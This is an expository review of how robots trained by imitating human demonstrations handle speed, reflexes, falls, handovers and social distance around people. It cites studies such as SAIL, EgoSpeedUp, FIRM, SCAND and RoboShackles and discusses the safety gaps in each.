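People work much more slowly by teleoperation than with their own hands. *SPEEDTUNING* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that ALOHA operators need over 15 seconds to cut some tape and fix it to a box, and over 22 seconds to fit a velcro shoe onto a foot. By hand, a person finishes either job in less than 5 seconds. *DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that even operators with over 100 hours of experience could not match the fluency of their own hands, and attributes this to obstructed views, the missing sense of touch, delays in the equipment and the different shape of the robot.

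This slowness can protect people even though the operators have other reasons for it. A mug that moves slowly because the operator cannot see its handle still gives the man more time to pull back his arm.

Demonstration data tends to leave out rests. A demonstration normally starts when the task starts and ends when it succeeds, so a break between two demonstrations is part of neither. If the team trims idle stretches to save training time, it also removes pauses within a demonstration.

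Keeping the recording of the whole afternoon would not solve this for an ordinary cloned policy, which receives only the latest images and so cannot distinguish the first pass of the day from the three-hundredth. If the woman slows down as she tires, the policy learns a mixture of her fresh and tired paces, and nothing in its input indicates when to take a break.

### The same risk, many more times

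A robot can repeat one motion for hours, which raises the total risk even if each repetition is as safe as the human demonstrator's. If each pass has a probability p of burning somebody, say one in a million, then the expected number of burns in a year of N passes is Np, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| | Woman | Robot | Robot at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per day | 200 | 4,800 | 9,600 |
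| Passes in 250 days | 50,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,400,000 |
| Expected burns | 0.05 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Chance of at least one | 5% | 70% | 91% |

The robot in the middle column makes four passes a minute for 20 hours a day. Its yearly risk would match the woman's only if each of its passes were 24 times safer than hers.

If the robot replaces 24 people who made the same passes, the expected number of burns stays the same, but whoever sits beside it bears all the risk. The calculation also assumes that the risk per pass never changes, but the woman would probably take more care after nearly spilling coffee on someone. A policy that no longer learns would repeat the near miss whenever the same situation arose.

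### Removing the demonstrated pace

Speed also determines how much work a robot gets done, so researchers treat slow demonstrations as a defect. *SAIL* (Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran trained policies up to 4 times faster than the demonstrations in simulation and up to 3.2 times faster on real robots. DemoSpeedup shortens the demonstrations before training, and its policies ran up to 3 times faster. In one test, a robot sorted yoghurt bottles in 20 seconds instead of 57 and succeeded slightly more often. SPEEDTUNING made policies more than 2.4 times faster.

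All three methods leave some parts of a task slower than others:

- SAIL slows down where the path is complicated or the gripper is about to open or close.
- DemoSpeedup first trains a policy on the original recordings and samples many possible actions from it at each instant. Where the samples agree, it assumes that the task needs precision and speeds up less.
- SPEEDTUNING trains a second policy by trial and error to choose the speed, with one reward for going fast and another for completing the task.

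These rules can preserve the care a task requires. DemoSpeedup identified the careful withdrawal of a gripper from a plate it could have knocked over, and SPEEDTUNING learned to slow down while pouring almonds.

SAIL would probably not slow down for the woman's detour around the man's forearm, because the detour is a smooth curve with the gripper closed. If some recordings go wide of his arm and others go above it, the sampled actions would differ, and DemoSpeedup would treat this part as needing little precision. SPEEDTUNING would give its full reward to a fast pass that misses his arm by a centimetre.

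Li, Liu and Zhao also found that DemoSpeedup's rule can reduce task success, though they tested their own version of the rule, not the original system. In their simulations, the sampled actions varied most during fast transport, when operators were already close to the controller's limit. Speeding up those parts reduced success more than speeding up the others.

SAIL may also change how hard a robot presses. It trains the policy on the positions the robot reached, not the positions it was commanded to reach, and so discards the gap between the two, which produced the force in RUMI's whiteboard test. It then follows the reached positions with a stiffer controller, which presses harder on anything that blocks it. SAIL wiped a whiteboard in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 9 of 10 for a simpler accelerated policy. Arachchige and colleagues suspect that SAIL's controller handled sustained contact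 poorly.

The simulated results also warrant some caution. Arachchige and colleagues removed the joint torque limits so that torque would not restrict speed, and they saw that a faster robot could accidentally throw a can out of its workspace.

### Taking the pace from human video

*EgoSpeedUp* (Oh, Domae and Yagi, 2026) uses people's pace as a guide to how fast a robot should do each part of a task. Its dataset has 80 teleoperated robot demonstrations and 40 first-person human demonstrations for each of two tasks. In one, the robot straightens a rope, which is easier with a quick swing. In the other, it moves a block with two others stacked on top, which fall if the robot moves too fast.

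The method divides every recording into four phases, such as approach, grasp, place and release. For each phase of a robot recording, it calculates a speed-up factor

v = max(1, average of (robot steps / human steps))

where the average runs over the human recordings. It then trains the policy on robot actions sped up by that factor.

| | Original policy | EgoSpeedUp |
|---|---|---|
| Rope: success | 60% | 80% |
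| Rope: mean time | 14.76 s | 5.60 s |
| Block: success | 55% | 85% |
| Block: mean time | 14.48 s | 12.89 s |

Across both tasks, EgoSpeedUp raised success by 25 percentage points and cut the time of successful runs by 36.5%. Speeding everything up by a factor of 4 gave 40% success, compared with 82.5% for EgoSpeedUp. Using human video to set a single speed-up factor for the whole recording lowered success by 17.5 points. These comparisons suggest that the timing of individual phases carries useful information, though each success rate comes from only 20 trials.

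Human pace therefore seems to transfer as a signal of which parts of a task can be done quickly, but the robot did not copy the human's speed. The factor compares recorded steps, and the human recordings had about 20 steps a second while the robot's had 10. A factor of 1 therefore means the person is twice as fast as the robot, so the method targets about half the human pace.

Some human caution could transfer in the same way. If the woman slows down beside the man, her phase takes more steps and the robot speeds up less. But the factor never falls below 1, so her caution cannot make the robot slower than the teleoperated demonstrations. Each phase also has a single factor, so if she slowed down over the last 10 cm, the robot would move slightly slower throughout the phase instead of slowing down near his hand.

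Neither task involved a person near the robot. A pace that suits a light human arm may also be too fast for a heavy robot arm, which can hit harder and need more room to stop. The evaluations of the other speed-up methods also leave open whether the faster pace is safe near people and whether it suits a heavy arm.

| Study | Method | Reported speed-up | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arachchige and colleagues | SAIL | Up to 4 times in simulation, 3.2 on real robots | Success, time, throughput, smoothness |
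| Guo and colleagues | DemoSpeedup | Up to 3 times | Success, time |
| Yuan and colleagues | SPEEDTUNING | Over 2.4 times | Success, speed |
| Li, Liu and Zhao | Merging steps within the controller's limit | Demonstrations 1.25 to 1.89 times faster | Success, time, tracking error, falls |
| Oh and colleagues | EgoSpeedUp | 2.63 times for the rope, 1.12 for the block | Success, time |

None of the five papers reports contact force or clearance from people. The closest measure to safety is how often the robot fell. Li, Liu and Zhao had a simulated humanoid follow 429 recorded motions that it could complete at normal speed without falling. When they doubled the speed throughout, it fell in 10% of them. Their method, which sped up each part of a motion only as far as the joints' usual speeds allowed, reduced falls to 4% at an average of 2.3 times normal speed.

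### More force with the same success

Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, tested whether a policy handles changes in speed as well as the expert it imitates. In their simulation, ParcelStow, a humanoid picks up a 120-gram parcel, turns it and slides it into a box with 10 mm to spare on each side. The expert, a hand-written program rather than a person, produced 297 successful demonstrations at speeds from half to twice normal. Only the phases after the pickup changed speed. The researchers then trained policies on these demonstrations with the action-chunking method of Zhao and colleagues.

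| Speed | Expert's success | Best policy's success |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 100% | 84% |
| Normal | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 99% | 91% |
| Double | 84% | 53% |

The policy's success rate fell more than the expert's at double speed, even though the demonstrations covered all four speeds. A test at normal speed would have shown no difference between them. Most of the policy's failures at double speed were parcels left misaligned in the box. Two more policies that differed only in their random starting parameters succeeded less often at normal speed (70% and 62%), and their success rates also fell more than the expert's at double speed. Extra data helped mainly at normal speed, where going from 100 to 297 demonstrations raised success from 44% to 100%. At double speed, the same increase raised it only from 44% to 53%.

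This policy became less reliable at half speed, which also matters for safety because slowing a robot down near people is an obvious precaution.

Enwerem and colleagues also measured how hard the expert's parcel pressed against the box. At 1.5 times normal speed, the median peak force rose about 50%, from 3.1 to 4.7 newtons, while success fell by only one percentage point. Each cycle took 11.5 seconds instead of 14.1, so a robot working without breaks would also press against the box more often, completing about 313 cycles an hour instead of 255.

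## Self-protection, reflexes and falling

Suppose the woman's hand is halfway across the table when hot coffee splashes onto her fingers. Her arm jerks back before she has time to think, and the rest of the coffee may land on the man. The reflex protects her hand but not him, and a robot with a metal gripper would gain nothing by copying it.

Most self-protection happens before anything hurts. A person demonstrating a task keeps her fingers off the hot side of a mug and avoids knocking one arm against the other. These precautions appear in recordings as gaps between her body and whatever could injure it. They can also protect other people, because the side of the mug that would burn her would also burn someone she hands it to. A robot that feels no heat could grip the mug anywhere and might offer that person the hot side.

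### Withdrawal from pain

Thorell, Mahns and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental nerve block study on painful withdrawal reflex responses in humans*, gave people small electric shocks to the sole of the foot and recorded the activity of a shin muscle. In 198 responses from 22 people, the muscle became active 65 to 137 milliseconds after the shock, with a mean of 91. Six participants also pressed a button as soon as they felt pain, which took about 259 milliseconds. A hand moving at 1 m/s travels 9 cm in 91 milliseconds and 26 cm in 259.

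The arm reacts about as fast. In *The nociceptive withdrawal reflex does not adapt to joint position change* (2013), Eckert and Riley shocked the index fingers of ten adults and found typical delays of 78 milliseconds in a shoulder muscle and 86 in a forearm muscle. The timing did not differ significantly between five arm positions. The withdrawal force was much the same after 200 practice trials of pushing or pulling, which fits the idea that the reflex develops over years of using one body.

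Pain is often not enough to trigger the withdrawal reflex. In Thorell and colleagues' study, the median current that caused pain was 2 milliamps, while triggering the reflex took 13.5. In arm experiments, Serrao and colleagues found no measurable movement at one or two times the pain threshold, and at four times the threshold the elbow bent by only about 6.5°. A recording of motion would therefore miss many painful contacts.

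### Why recordings contain few reflexes

Successful demonstrations rarely trigger a reflex. If one pass in a thousand splashes the woman's fingers, 200 recordings have an 18% chance of including at least one splash. At 1.5 seconds per pass and 50 steps a second, a half-second withdrawal would then make up 25 of the 15,000 recorded steps. The team would probably delete that recording because the coffee spilled. In teleoperation, the operator's fingers never touch the mug, so a splash cannot trigger the reflex.

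Automatic filters can remove flinches and falls from human motion data. In *Make Tracking Easy*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) discard recordings with very jerky movement or with the body's centre of mass far outside its base of support. Both rules catch bad data, but flinches are also jerky, and a falling person's centre of mass is outside their base of support. Large motion-capture collections such as AMASS also lack realistic falls followed by getting up, according to *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025).

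Researchers who stage falls have to make them safe. In the experiments behind *Fall Injury Avoidance Strategy Scale (FIAS)*, participants leaned 10° from vertical with their arms crossed and eyes closed until a catch released them. They wore helmets, wrist guards and hip protectors, and landed on padding. People may protect themselves less under these conditions than they would when falling onto concrete.

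Even a recorded reflex would be hard for a cloned policy to use. The cameras don't measure heat, so the policy has no signal for when to withdraw.

### Retargeting a whole body

Whole-body retargeting has to preserve many of these protective gaps at once. Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025), in *Retargeting Matters*, describe a method called GMR, which works as follows:

1. An engineer matches key parts of the human body to the robot's, such as the torso, hands and feet, and sets how much each match counts.
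2. The software lines up the two bodies in a resting pose.
3. It scales the human positions to the robot's size, with a separate factor for each body part.
4. For each frame, it searches for joint angles that match the human pose within the robot's joint limits. It first matches orientations and the positions of the hands and feet, then refines the positions of all the key parts.
5. It shifts the finished motion vertically so that the lowest point touches the ground.

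A tracking policy then learns to follow the result in a physics simulator, where it earns rewards for staying close to the reference motion.

The search in the fourth step minimises

Σ w_R ‖R_human ⊖ R_robot(q)‖² + Σ w_p ‖p_target − p_robot(q)‖², with q_min ≤ q ≤ q_max

Here q is the robot's position and joint angles, R is the orientation of a body part and p its position, ⊖ is the difference between two orientations, and the weights w come from the first step. The formula has no term for balance, collisions between the robot's own limbs, or people nearby. A human forearm cannot pass through the ribs, so recording human motion never required a rule against it. On a robot with different proportions, the same pose can put one limb inside another.

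Araújo and colleagues compared GMR with two other open methods, PHC and ProtoMotions, and with a dataset retargeted by the robot maker Unitree. They tested 21 human motions, from walking to martial arts, on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. For 14 of the motions, nearly every run succeeded whichever method they used. Failures on the others often came from visible faults in the reference motion. PHC sank the robot into the floor in two long dances, by 60 cm in one, and the policies trained on these references never finished the dances. ProtoMotions made the legs pass through each other in a stop-and-go run, and the policy trained on it succeeded in 26% of trials in a second simulator. GMR produced sudden jumps at the waist in another dance, where success fell to 51%.

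Feet that should stay planted can also slide along the floor. Araújo and colleagues trace many such faults to the scaling step, and find that feet slide unless the body's overall movement is scaled evenly. They count a run as successful if the robot reaches the end of the motion without straying too far from the reference, so a policy could pass even if the robot's arm bumps its own hip.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues measured some of these faults. They trained policies to follow retargeted motions in a physics simulator, then recorded what the robot did. They used these recordings to train a neural network, NMR, to convert human motion into motion the robot can perform, and tested it on 82 motions that were not in its training data.

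| Method | Frames with self-collision | Frames with a joint near its limit | Frames with a sudden joint jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMR | 1.91% | 43.21% | 0.11% |
| PHUMA | 4.95% | 21.32% | 0.02% |
| NMR | 0.87% | 16.80% | 0% |

PHUMA, an earlier method with extra physical constraints, had fewer joints near their limits than GMR but more than twice as many self-collisions. Joints counted as near their limits if they were within 0.05 radians (about 3°), so they had not necessarily exceeded their range. The self-collision count excludes the hands, which are the parts most likely to touch the rest of the body.

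The jumps are rare, but they can turn a gentle movement into a fast one. In one recording, a person raised and lowered their arms. In GMR's version, the right shoulder stuck near its limit for 0.4 seconds and then turned 1.5 radians in 0.2 seconds. At that rate, a hand half a metre from the joint would move at 3.75 m/s. The person's own movement posed no danger to somebody standing beside them. A tracking policy might smooth out the jump.

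### Learning to fall from people

Falling tests self-protection more severely, because the body has to hit something. *An Initial Passive Phase That Limits the Time to Recover* reports that a fall from standing lasts about 700 milliseconds before impact, and that the body moves mostly passively during the first part. People still protect themselves fairly well. Hsiao and Robinovitch (1998), in *COMMON PROTECTIVE MOVEMENTS GOVERN UNEXPECTED FALLS FROM STANDING HEIGHT*, note that any fall from standing has enough energy to break a hip, yet only 1% to 2% of falls among elderly people cause a hip fracture.

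The choice of demonstrator matters, though. *Fall incidents unraveled* analysed 26 filmed falls by three frail older people, who hit their heads in 16 and landed on a hand or wrist in only 12. In *Influence of the Backward Fall Technique on the Transverse Linear Acceleration*, students trained in handball or certain martial arts protected their heads better in backward falls than students who practised no particular sport.

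Xu and colleagues built a fall-safety policy, FIRM, from five human falls filmed with a single camera (two forwards, two sideways and one backwards). They retargeted these to the 1.3 m, 35 kg G1 robot and kept only a sparse series of key poses. For each fall, they trained a policy to pass through the poses and stand up again. The policy lost reward for hard contacts, abrupt changes in momentum and rapidly rising forces. During training, the simulator cut the motors for up to a second so that the robot really fell.

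A robot that learns only from falls might treat every stumble as a fall. Xu and colleagues therefore added shortcuts from early in a fall to a later pose at a similar height, which let the robot regain its balance instead. They used 4.5 million examples from these policies to train the final policy. As the robot moves, a small network repeatedly picks the stored pose that best suits the robot's current state.

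In simulation, FIRM reduced the force and acceleration at the base of the robot's body compared with going limp or following the human poses alone. Its advantage was much smaller inside the joints. The peak internal force averaged 41.2 newtons with FIRM and 42.4 newtons with a policy that followed the human poses closely, with a standard deviation of about 18 newtons for both.

On uneven simulated ground, FIRM got up in 93% of trials, compared with 23% for HoST, an earlier method that learns without human examples. HoST did slightly better on flat ground. On a real G1, FIRM stood up in 10 of 10 trials on a mat and 8 of 10 on a slippery surface. Unitree's own controller, a fixed routine, succeeded in 10 and 7, so FIRM showed little advantage in the real trials. These trials measured successful recoveries, not the force of the landing.

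### Whom a copied fall protects

Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observe that people who fall shield the head and neck first, then the torso, and may sacrifice an arm to do so. Human skin and bone heal, but a robot with a broken wrist stops working until someone repairs it. The mountain bikers in *Utilization of recommended safe-landing strategies during falls in mountain biking*, however, were divided on whether to put out their arms, which can protect the face but break a bone.

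Shi and colleagues first rewarded a simulated G1 for bracing with its arms. The robot pushed them straight against the ground, which would probably have broken a real robot's joints. They replaced that reward with penalties for impacts across the whole body, and extra penalties for the head, torso and pelvis. The robot then learned to bend its arms into a triangle that spreads the impact over several joints. This reduced contact forces more than going limp, holding a fixed pose or running an ordinary balance controller. *SafeFall* (2025) also trains a protective policy to minimise hardware damage, but activates it only when a separate model predicts an unavoidable fall.

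None of these policies is designed to protect a bystander. If a 35 kg robot's centre of mass drops half a metre, the fall releases about 170 joules. The limit for a brief impact on the forearm, worked out earlier from ISO/TS 15066, is about 1.3 joules. A bystander would absorb only part of the 170 joules, but even a small part could exceed the limit. Spreading the arms and legs may soften the robot's landing but make the robot more likely to hit somebody next to it.

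Better human demonstrations would not solve this for FIRM, because its policy senses only the robot's own body. Even if one of the five people had twisted away from a child while falling, the policy could not learn when to do the same.

Copying people's attempts to catch themselves could also cause harm. *Interactions during falls with environmental objects* analysed videos of 1,759 falls in long-term care and estimated a 32% probability that a falling person would deliberately reach for or brace against an object. A robot that copied this at the table might grab the cloth or the man's chair.

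Some developers now treat recovery as a skill that each robot should learn in its own body. *METATRON* (Tessler, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) retargets human motion for activities such as dancing and sitting on furniture. But it generates push recoveries and get-up motions directly in simulation for each robot, because recovery has to suit the robot's dynamics and its contacts with the ground.

### Transferring human corrections

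Part of a human correction can transfer if the robot learns the movement from its own data. *EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded people correcting staged failures in four tabletop tasks, such as stacking cubes and putting a brush in a cup. People could record about ten times as many corrections per hour with their own hands as by teleoperation.

The method reduces the rest of each correction to four numbers, which describe how the size of the movement changes over a short period. It leaves out direction, contact and motor commands, which the policy learns from robot recordings. A separate output, the recovery gate, predicts whether the current situation needs a correction, and the four numbers affect the robot's actions only when it does.

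Ge and colleagues ran each policy on a real robot from 80 failed starting positions, 20 per task. All the policies learned from 50 successful robot demonstrations.

| Additional training data | Success from a failed start |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 300 human corrections | 8.8% |
| 50 robot corrections | 52.5% |
| 50 robot corrections, 300 human successes | 65.0% |
| 50 robot corrections, 300 human corrections, mixed directly | 71.2% |
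| The same data with the EgoRecovery method | 85.0% |

Human corrections helped considerably when combined with robot corrections but were almost useless without them. Some of the gain came from having more human data, since human recordings without any failures also raised success from 52.5% to 65%. Using the extra recording time to collect 30 more robot corrections instead gave a success rate of 60%.

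The tests measured whether the robot could rescue a task and complete it in time, not whether it could protect anyone. The test failures also resembled those in the robot's training data. The method discards direction, which is essential to self-protection. A person who touches a hot pan may show a robot when to withdraw and how far, but the robot must still work out which direction is safe.

### Artificial pain reflexes

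Engineers can also program a withdrawal reflex directly. Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026), in *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, covered a robot arm with ten pressure pads and converted the pressure into a "pain gain" between 0 and 1. Below 6 hectopascals, the gain is zero and the robot carries on. The gain rises to 0.35 at 12 hectopascals and to 1 at 20. The 0.35 comes from the human arm experiments, in which a stimulus at three times the pain threshold moved the elbow about 35% as far as one at four times the threshold.

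They compared three reflexes:

- The uniform reflex always bends four joints by the same amounts, wherever someone touches the arm.
- The human-based reflex varies the movement with the pressure and the place of contact, following studies of human withdrawal.
- The Cartesian reflex moves the touched pad directly away from the contact.

Fifteen people touched the robot and rated its reactions. They felt safest with the uniform reflex and judged it the most human-like, but considered the Cartesian reflex the most appropriate reaction to touch. The human-based reflex did not rank first on any measure. Babayeva and colleagues suggest that people value predictability and may expect a robot arm to move differently from a human one.

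The study did not compare how hard each reflex pressed on people, so their feeling safe does not show that they were safe. The uniform reflex ignores where the contact is, so it could push part of the arm towards the person who touched it. The pads also provide only about 25 readings a second, so a touch can go undetected for up to 40 milliseconds, nearly half the average human reflex delay.

*A hybrid sensory feedback system for thermal nociceptive warning and protection* describes a prosthetic hand that opens automatically when it touches something dangerously hot. Its median reaction time was 1.39 seconds, compared with 1.93 seconds when the wearer had to open it voluntarily. Identifying the heat took 0.75 seconds, about eight times the average delay of the human reflex.

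A reflex also has to suit the task. When the man takes the mug, his hand may press against the robot's. If the pressure passes 6 hectopascals, Babayeva and colleagues' controller interrupts the task, and the uniform reflex bends the robot's elbow by up to 73° while he is holding the handle. An earlier system by Vorndamme and colleagues chooses among reactions that continue, relax or abandon the task. For a handover, the robot would have to distinguish a hand taking the mug from an arm in its way, and a pressure reading alone may not be enough to tell them apart.

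## Social norms and people nearby

The woman's detour around the man's forearm follows a social norm, because it protects his skin rather than hers. People follow similar norms when they keep their distance from strangers, give way in doorways, avoid reaching across someone who is eating, and pass a knife handle first.

The same social norm can be a matter of manners or of safety, depending on what a person is carrying. Reaching across someone with an empty hand is rude, but doing so with a cup of hot coffee could burn them.

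### How close people come

Interpersonal distance is the smallest separation at which people feel comfortable, according to *Cultural and relational factors in interpersonal distance regulation*. *Interpersonal Distance in the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis* lists the zones proposed by the anthropologist Edward Hall as up to 45 cm for partners and family, 45 to 120 cm for close friends, and 120 to 365 cm for strangers. Hall based these zones only on observed cases. Controlled experiments have consistently found a smaller personal space, with a radius of about 1 m, and people often feel uncomfortable when a stranger enters it.

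In a Croatian survey from before the Covid-19 pandemic, 614 people marked on a drawing of two figures how close the other person could come. The averages, reported in *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System*, were 109 cm for a stranger, 90 cm for an acquaintance and 76 cm for someone close. Individual answers varied a lot, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 cm. A weakness of a similar survey across many countries, according to the magazine The Psychologist, is that it recorded participants' stated preferences without observing their behavior.

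The preferred distance also depends on what people know about each other. *Contextual modulation of preferred social distance during the Covid-19 pandemic* reports the distances people preferred in several imagined encounters. They wanted 1.72 m from someone they lived with and 4.64 m from a stranger. They wanted 2.40 m from a friend back from a bicycle ride but 3.36 m from a friend who worked in a hospital. Videos of the last two encounters could show the same two friends standing almost a metre further apart in one than in the other, with no visible reason for the difference.

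Demonstrators may not be able to explain why they keep a certain distance from other people. *Keeping social distance in a classroom while interacting via a telepresence robot* describes the choice of distance as spontaneous, because people follow a norm they have absorbed and no longer think about.

A fixed distance rule would not work at the table. To give the man his coffee, the woman has to come well within 1 m of him, and he doesn't mind because he wants the coffee. If she came that close while he was asleep in the chair, she might startle him and make him knock the mug.

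### Handing things over

People change how they hold an object when they are about to give it to someone. *A systematic review of handover actions in human dyads* (Kopnarski, Rudisch and Voelcker-Rehage, 2023) describes an experiment with 34 people and 17 everyday objects. Participants used a precision grip, with the fingertips and thumb, in 73.6% of handovers but only 50.9% of trials without a partner. A precision grip covers less of the object, leaving more of it free for the receiver.

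The receiver can affect the giver's movement even before the giver picks up the object. In another experiment that Kopnarski and colleagues review, 13 people reached for an egg-shaped object, and their fingers took longer to close around it when they were going to hand it over. In a third, with ten people, givers chose a hold that was comfortable for both sides, though the reviewers rate that experiment's risk of bias as high.

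When people hand over an object, the giver starts to release it as the receiver touches it, and loosens their grip faster if the receiver's hand arrives faster. Givers who cannot see the hand coming start later. A robot that copied only the average delay before release could drop the object before a slow receiver had hold of it.

*The Grasp Strategy of a Robot Passer Influences Performance and Quality* names three things that make a handover efficient and comfortable: where it takes place, which way the object faces, and which part the giver leaves free. With a knife, the second and third also prevent cuts. The handle has to face the receiver, so the woman has to hold the blade, probably by its blunt back, although holding the handle would be safer for her. A metal gripper doesn't face this conflict, so it could follow the norm more easily than she can.

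A robot has to learn that when it passes someone a knife, the norm is to offer the handle. If all its demonstrations show people putting knives in a drawer, it sees only people holding knives by the handle. If it used the same grasp to pass someone a knife, it would offer them the blade.

### Whether anyone else is in the recording

A demonstrator working alone has nobody to make way for, so more hours of such recordings add no examples of yielding or handing objects over. It is hard to say how much manipulation data has this gap. *ROBOSHACKLES* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) edited images from the DROID collection to create dangerous scenes. Its instructions told the editing software to leave any visible person or body part unchanged, and to add a hand if nobody was visible. DROID therefore seems to include scenes with and without people, but the paper does not count them, and a visible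 person may be the operator.

Some datasets record people working together. *COACT* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) used motion capture of pairs of people lifting, carrying and putting down objects. One person's motion was retargeted to a Unitree G1 humanoid, which carried objects with a human partner and succeeded in 76.67% of 120 real trials.

Even here, training kept only part of what the second person did. In the simulator, a controller replaced the partner and applied forces to the object near where the partner's hands had been. This taught the robot to share a load, but the simulated partner had no feet for the robot to avoid stepping on. The robot's reference motion may still preserve the spacing between the two people, but only as part of a path to copy.

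### What robots learn among pedestrians

Navigation research offers more evidence, since pedestrians are part of the task. For *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*, Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022) recorded 8.7 hours of four people steering two robots, the wheeled Jackal and the four-legged Spot, around a university campus in Austin, Texas. Labels mark twelve kinds of situation, including narrow doorways, street crossings and groups in conversation. Some are rare, with only six examples each of blind corners and queue crossings.

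Karnan and colleagues trained a policy on the Spot's recordings by behaviour cloning. The policy also received the route proposed by move_base, a standard planner with no social rules. Fourteen people then met the robot indoors, once while standing in its path and once while walking towards it. They rated the cloned policy 4.39 out of 5 for being considerate and 4.71 for how safe they felt. They gave move_base 2.86 and 2.89.

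The demonstrators did not all follow the same norm. A classifier given ten seconds of data could tell two of them apart on the same route 74% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A policy trained on their combined data to minimise squared error can average a pass on the left and a pass on the right into a path straight through the pedestrian.

Karnan and colleagues warn that their recordings may also contain regional habits, such as keeping to the right and overtaking on the left. The operators walked about 2 m behind the robot, so pedestrians may have been making room for the operator as well as the robot.

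Much of a robot's navigation around people may not need social knowledge. *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation* (Raj, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared planned paths with those of SCAND's human operators. In over 80% of scenes, move_base, which has no built-in social rules, stayed within 1 m of the operator's path, and three planners with such rules did no better. In about 5% of scenes, the planners strayed by more than 3 m. These scenes often called for judgement, such as approaching a queue slowly and expecting people to make room.

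However, the 80% figure is weak evidence of safety. Two paths can be within 1 m of each other even when one passes a pedestrian at arm's length and the other hits them. The measure also doesn't account for timing, so a robot that took the operator's exact path two seconds early could hit someone who had not yet moved out of the way.

Behaviour cloning matched the operators' paths more closely than move_base did on SCAND's own test scenes, but it did much worse on newly recorded ones. Raj and colleagues then tested both on real robots, along with a hybrid that used move_base by default and switched to the cloned policy when a classifier predicted that move_base would behave badly. Ten people rated each scenario, and higher scores are better.

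| Robot and planner | Head-on approach | Intersection | Doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackal, move_base | 2.66 | 3.98 | 4.08 |
| Jackal, cloned policy | 3.63 | 2.49 | 2.84 |
| Jackal, hybrid | 4.04 | 4.06 | 3.89 |
| Spot, move_base | 3.73 | 2.72 | 3.29 |
| Spot, cloned policy | 3.41 | 3.13 | 3.54 |
| Spot, hybrid | 3.70 | 3.48 | 3.82 |

In most of its runs on the Jackal, the cloned policy either failed to reach the goal or came so close to a collision that the researchers had to step in.

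### Distance from a robot

At the intersection, people rated the same planner, move_base, 3.98 on the Jackal and 2.72 on the Spot. Raj and colleagues suspect that people expect a legged robot to sidestep as a person would, and find it unnatural when it doesn't. The two robots ran on different campuses with different participants, so the robot's body may not explain the whole difference.

These trials did not measure how far away people wanted the robot to stay, or vary its size or speed. The Croatian survey used human figures, so neither the trials nor the survey shows whether people want the same distance from a robot as from a person.

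A distance that people find comfortable can be too short for the robot to stop safely. The robot in the earlier stopping example needs 0.60 m to stop at 1 m/s, so a learned distance of 1 m would be enough for a person standing still. At 2 m/s, the Jackal's top speed in SCAND, the same calculation gives 1.40 m, so a robot that kept a distance of 1 m could not stop in time. A larger robot with the same brakes would need even more room.

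### Collisions after imitation

Learned policies still hit people fairly often. *Ratatouille* recorded 11 hours of driving on a busy campus, then tested each policy in 24 real runs with four to six people around the robot.

| Policy | Successful runs | Collisions per metre |
|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 38% | 0.06 |
| Improved training, same data | 79% | 0.01 |
| SCAND's cloning method | 25% | 0.08 |

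The plain policy hit someone about every 17 m. It would have ranked first on travel time alone, largely because it often drove straight into people. The improved policy's collisions were milder, and it often only clipped someone slightly while turning.

In 73% of the recorded data, the robot was following its planned path, so ignoring people would add little to a policy's average error. The operator could also read body language, while the robot received only people's positions, so its input would be the same whether someone was about to step forward or waiting.

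Adding a mirror image of every recording doubled the data and was one of the most effective improvements. However, mirroring also removes norms that distinguish left from right, an effect the tests did not cover. If the operator always passed on the right, the mirrored copies show passes on the left just as often, and the policy cannot learn which side is customary.

In *RANGER*, Pang, Xia and colleagues (2026) added explicit social objectives after imitation learning. They first trained a policy on simulated demonstrations, only a tenth of which came from human operators. They then trained it further on four skills, each with its own reward: avoiding collisions, yielding, merging into a stream of pedestrians and going around groups. Across 600 simulated runs in unfamiliar buildings, the share with a pedestrian collision fell from 25% to 14.67%, and the success rate rose from 57.5% to 63.33%.

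In one scene, the imitation-only policy drove into a pedestrian's path and hit them. The refined policy slowed down, let the pedestrian cross and then sped up. It still hit someone in about one run in seven, so these objectives improved yielding without making it dependable.

### RoboShackles

Filming robots injuring people would be unethical, so Yin and colleagues generated such scenes with AI models. One model wrote an instruction for editing a DROID image, another made the edit, and a third turned the edited image into a video. Reviewers removed faulty clips. Their dataset, RoboShackles, has 12,000 training clips, half of them ordinary DROID recordings, and 1,200 test clips of dangerous scenes.

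Two of its six hazard categories involve direct attacks, on a hand or on a whole person. In the other four, an ordinary-looking action creates a hazard. The researchers tested 13 robot models on the opening images and counted a response as unsafe if it contained any movement above a threshold of 0.01. Ten models responded unsafely every time, and the lowest unsafe rate was 95.67%.

They then retrained one model, World Guidance, to do nothing in the dangerous scenes and act normally in the others.

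| Category | Typical scene | Unsafe before | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | Knife near a hand | 96.5% | 0.5% |
| Human | Dangerous object near a person | 100% | 8.5% |
| Fire | Gas stove under a pot full of oil | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| Electrical | Plugged-in appliance beside a full sink | 100% | 8.5% |
| Water | Tap above a full sink | 100% | 8.5% |
| Falling | Object near the edge of a table | 99.5% | 18.0% |
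| Average | | 98.92% | 9.67% |

The retrained model lost some general skill. On harmless simulated tasks with one robot, average success fell from 73.7% to 64.1%, and from 54.9% to 52.7% when the scenes varied more. With another robot, it fell from 46.9% to 43.8%. A passage in the appendix reports a rise to 49.0%, but the results for the individual tasks average 43.8%. The effect varied by task. In the first comparison, success at picking up a can fell by 18 points, while success with drawers rose by 12.

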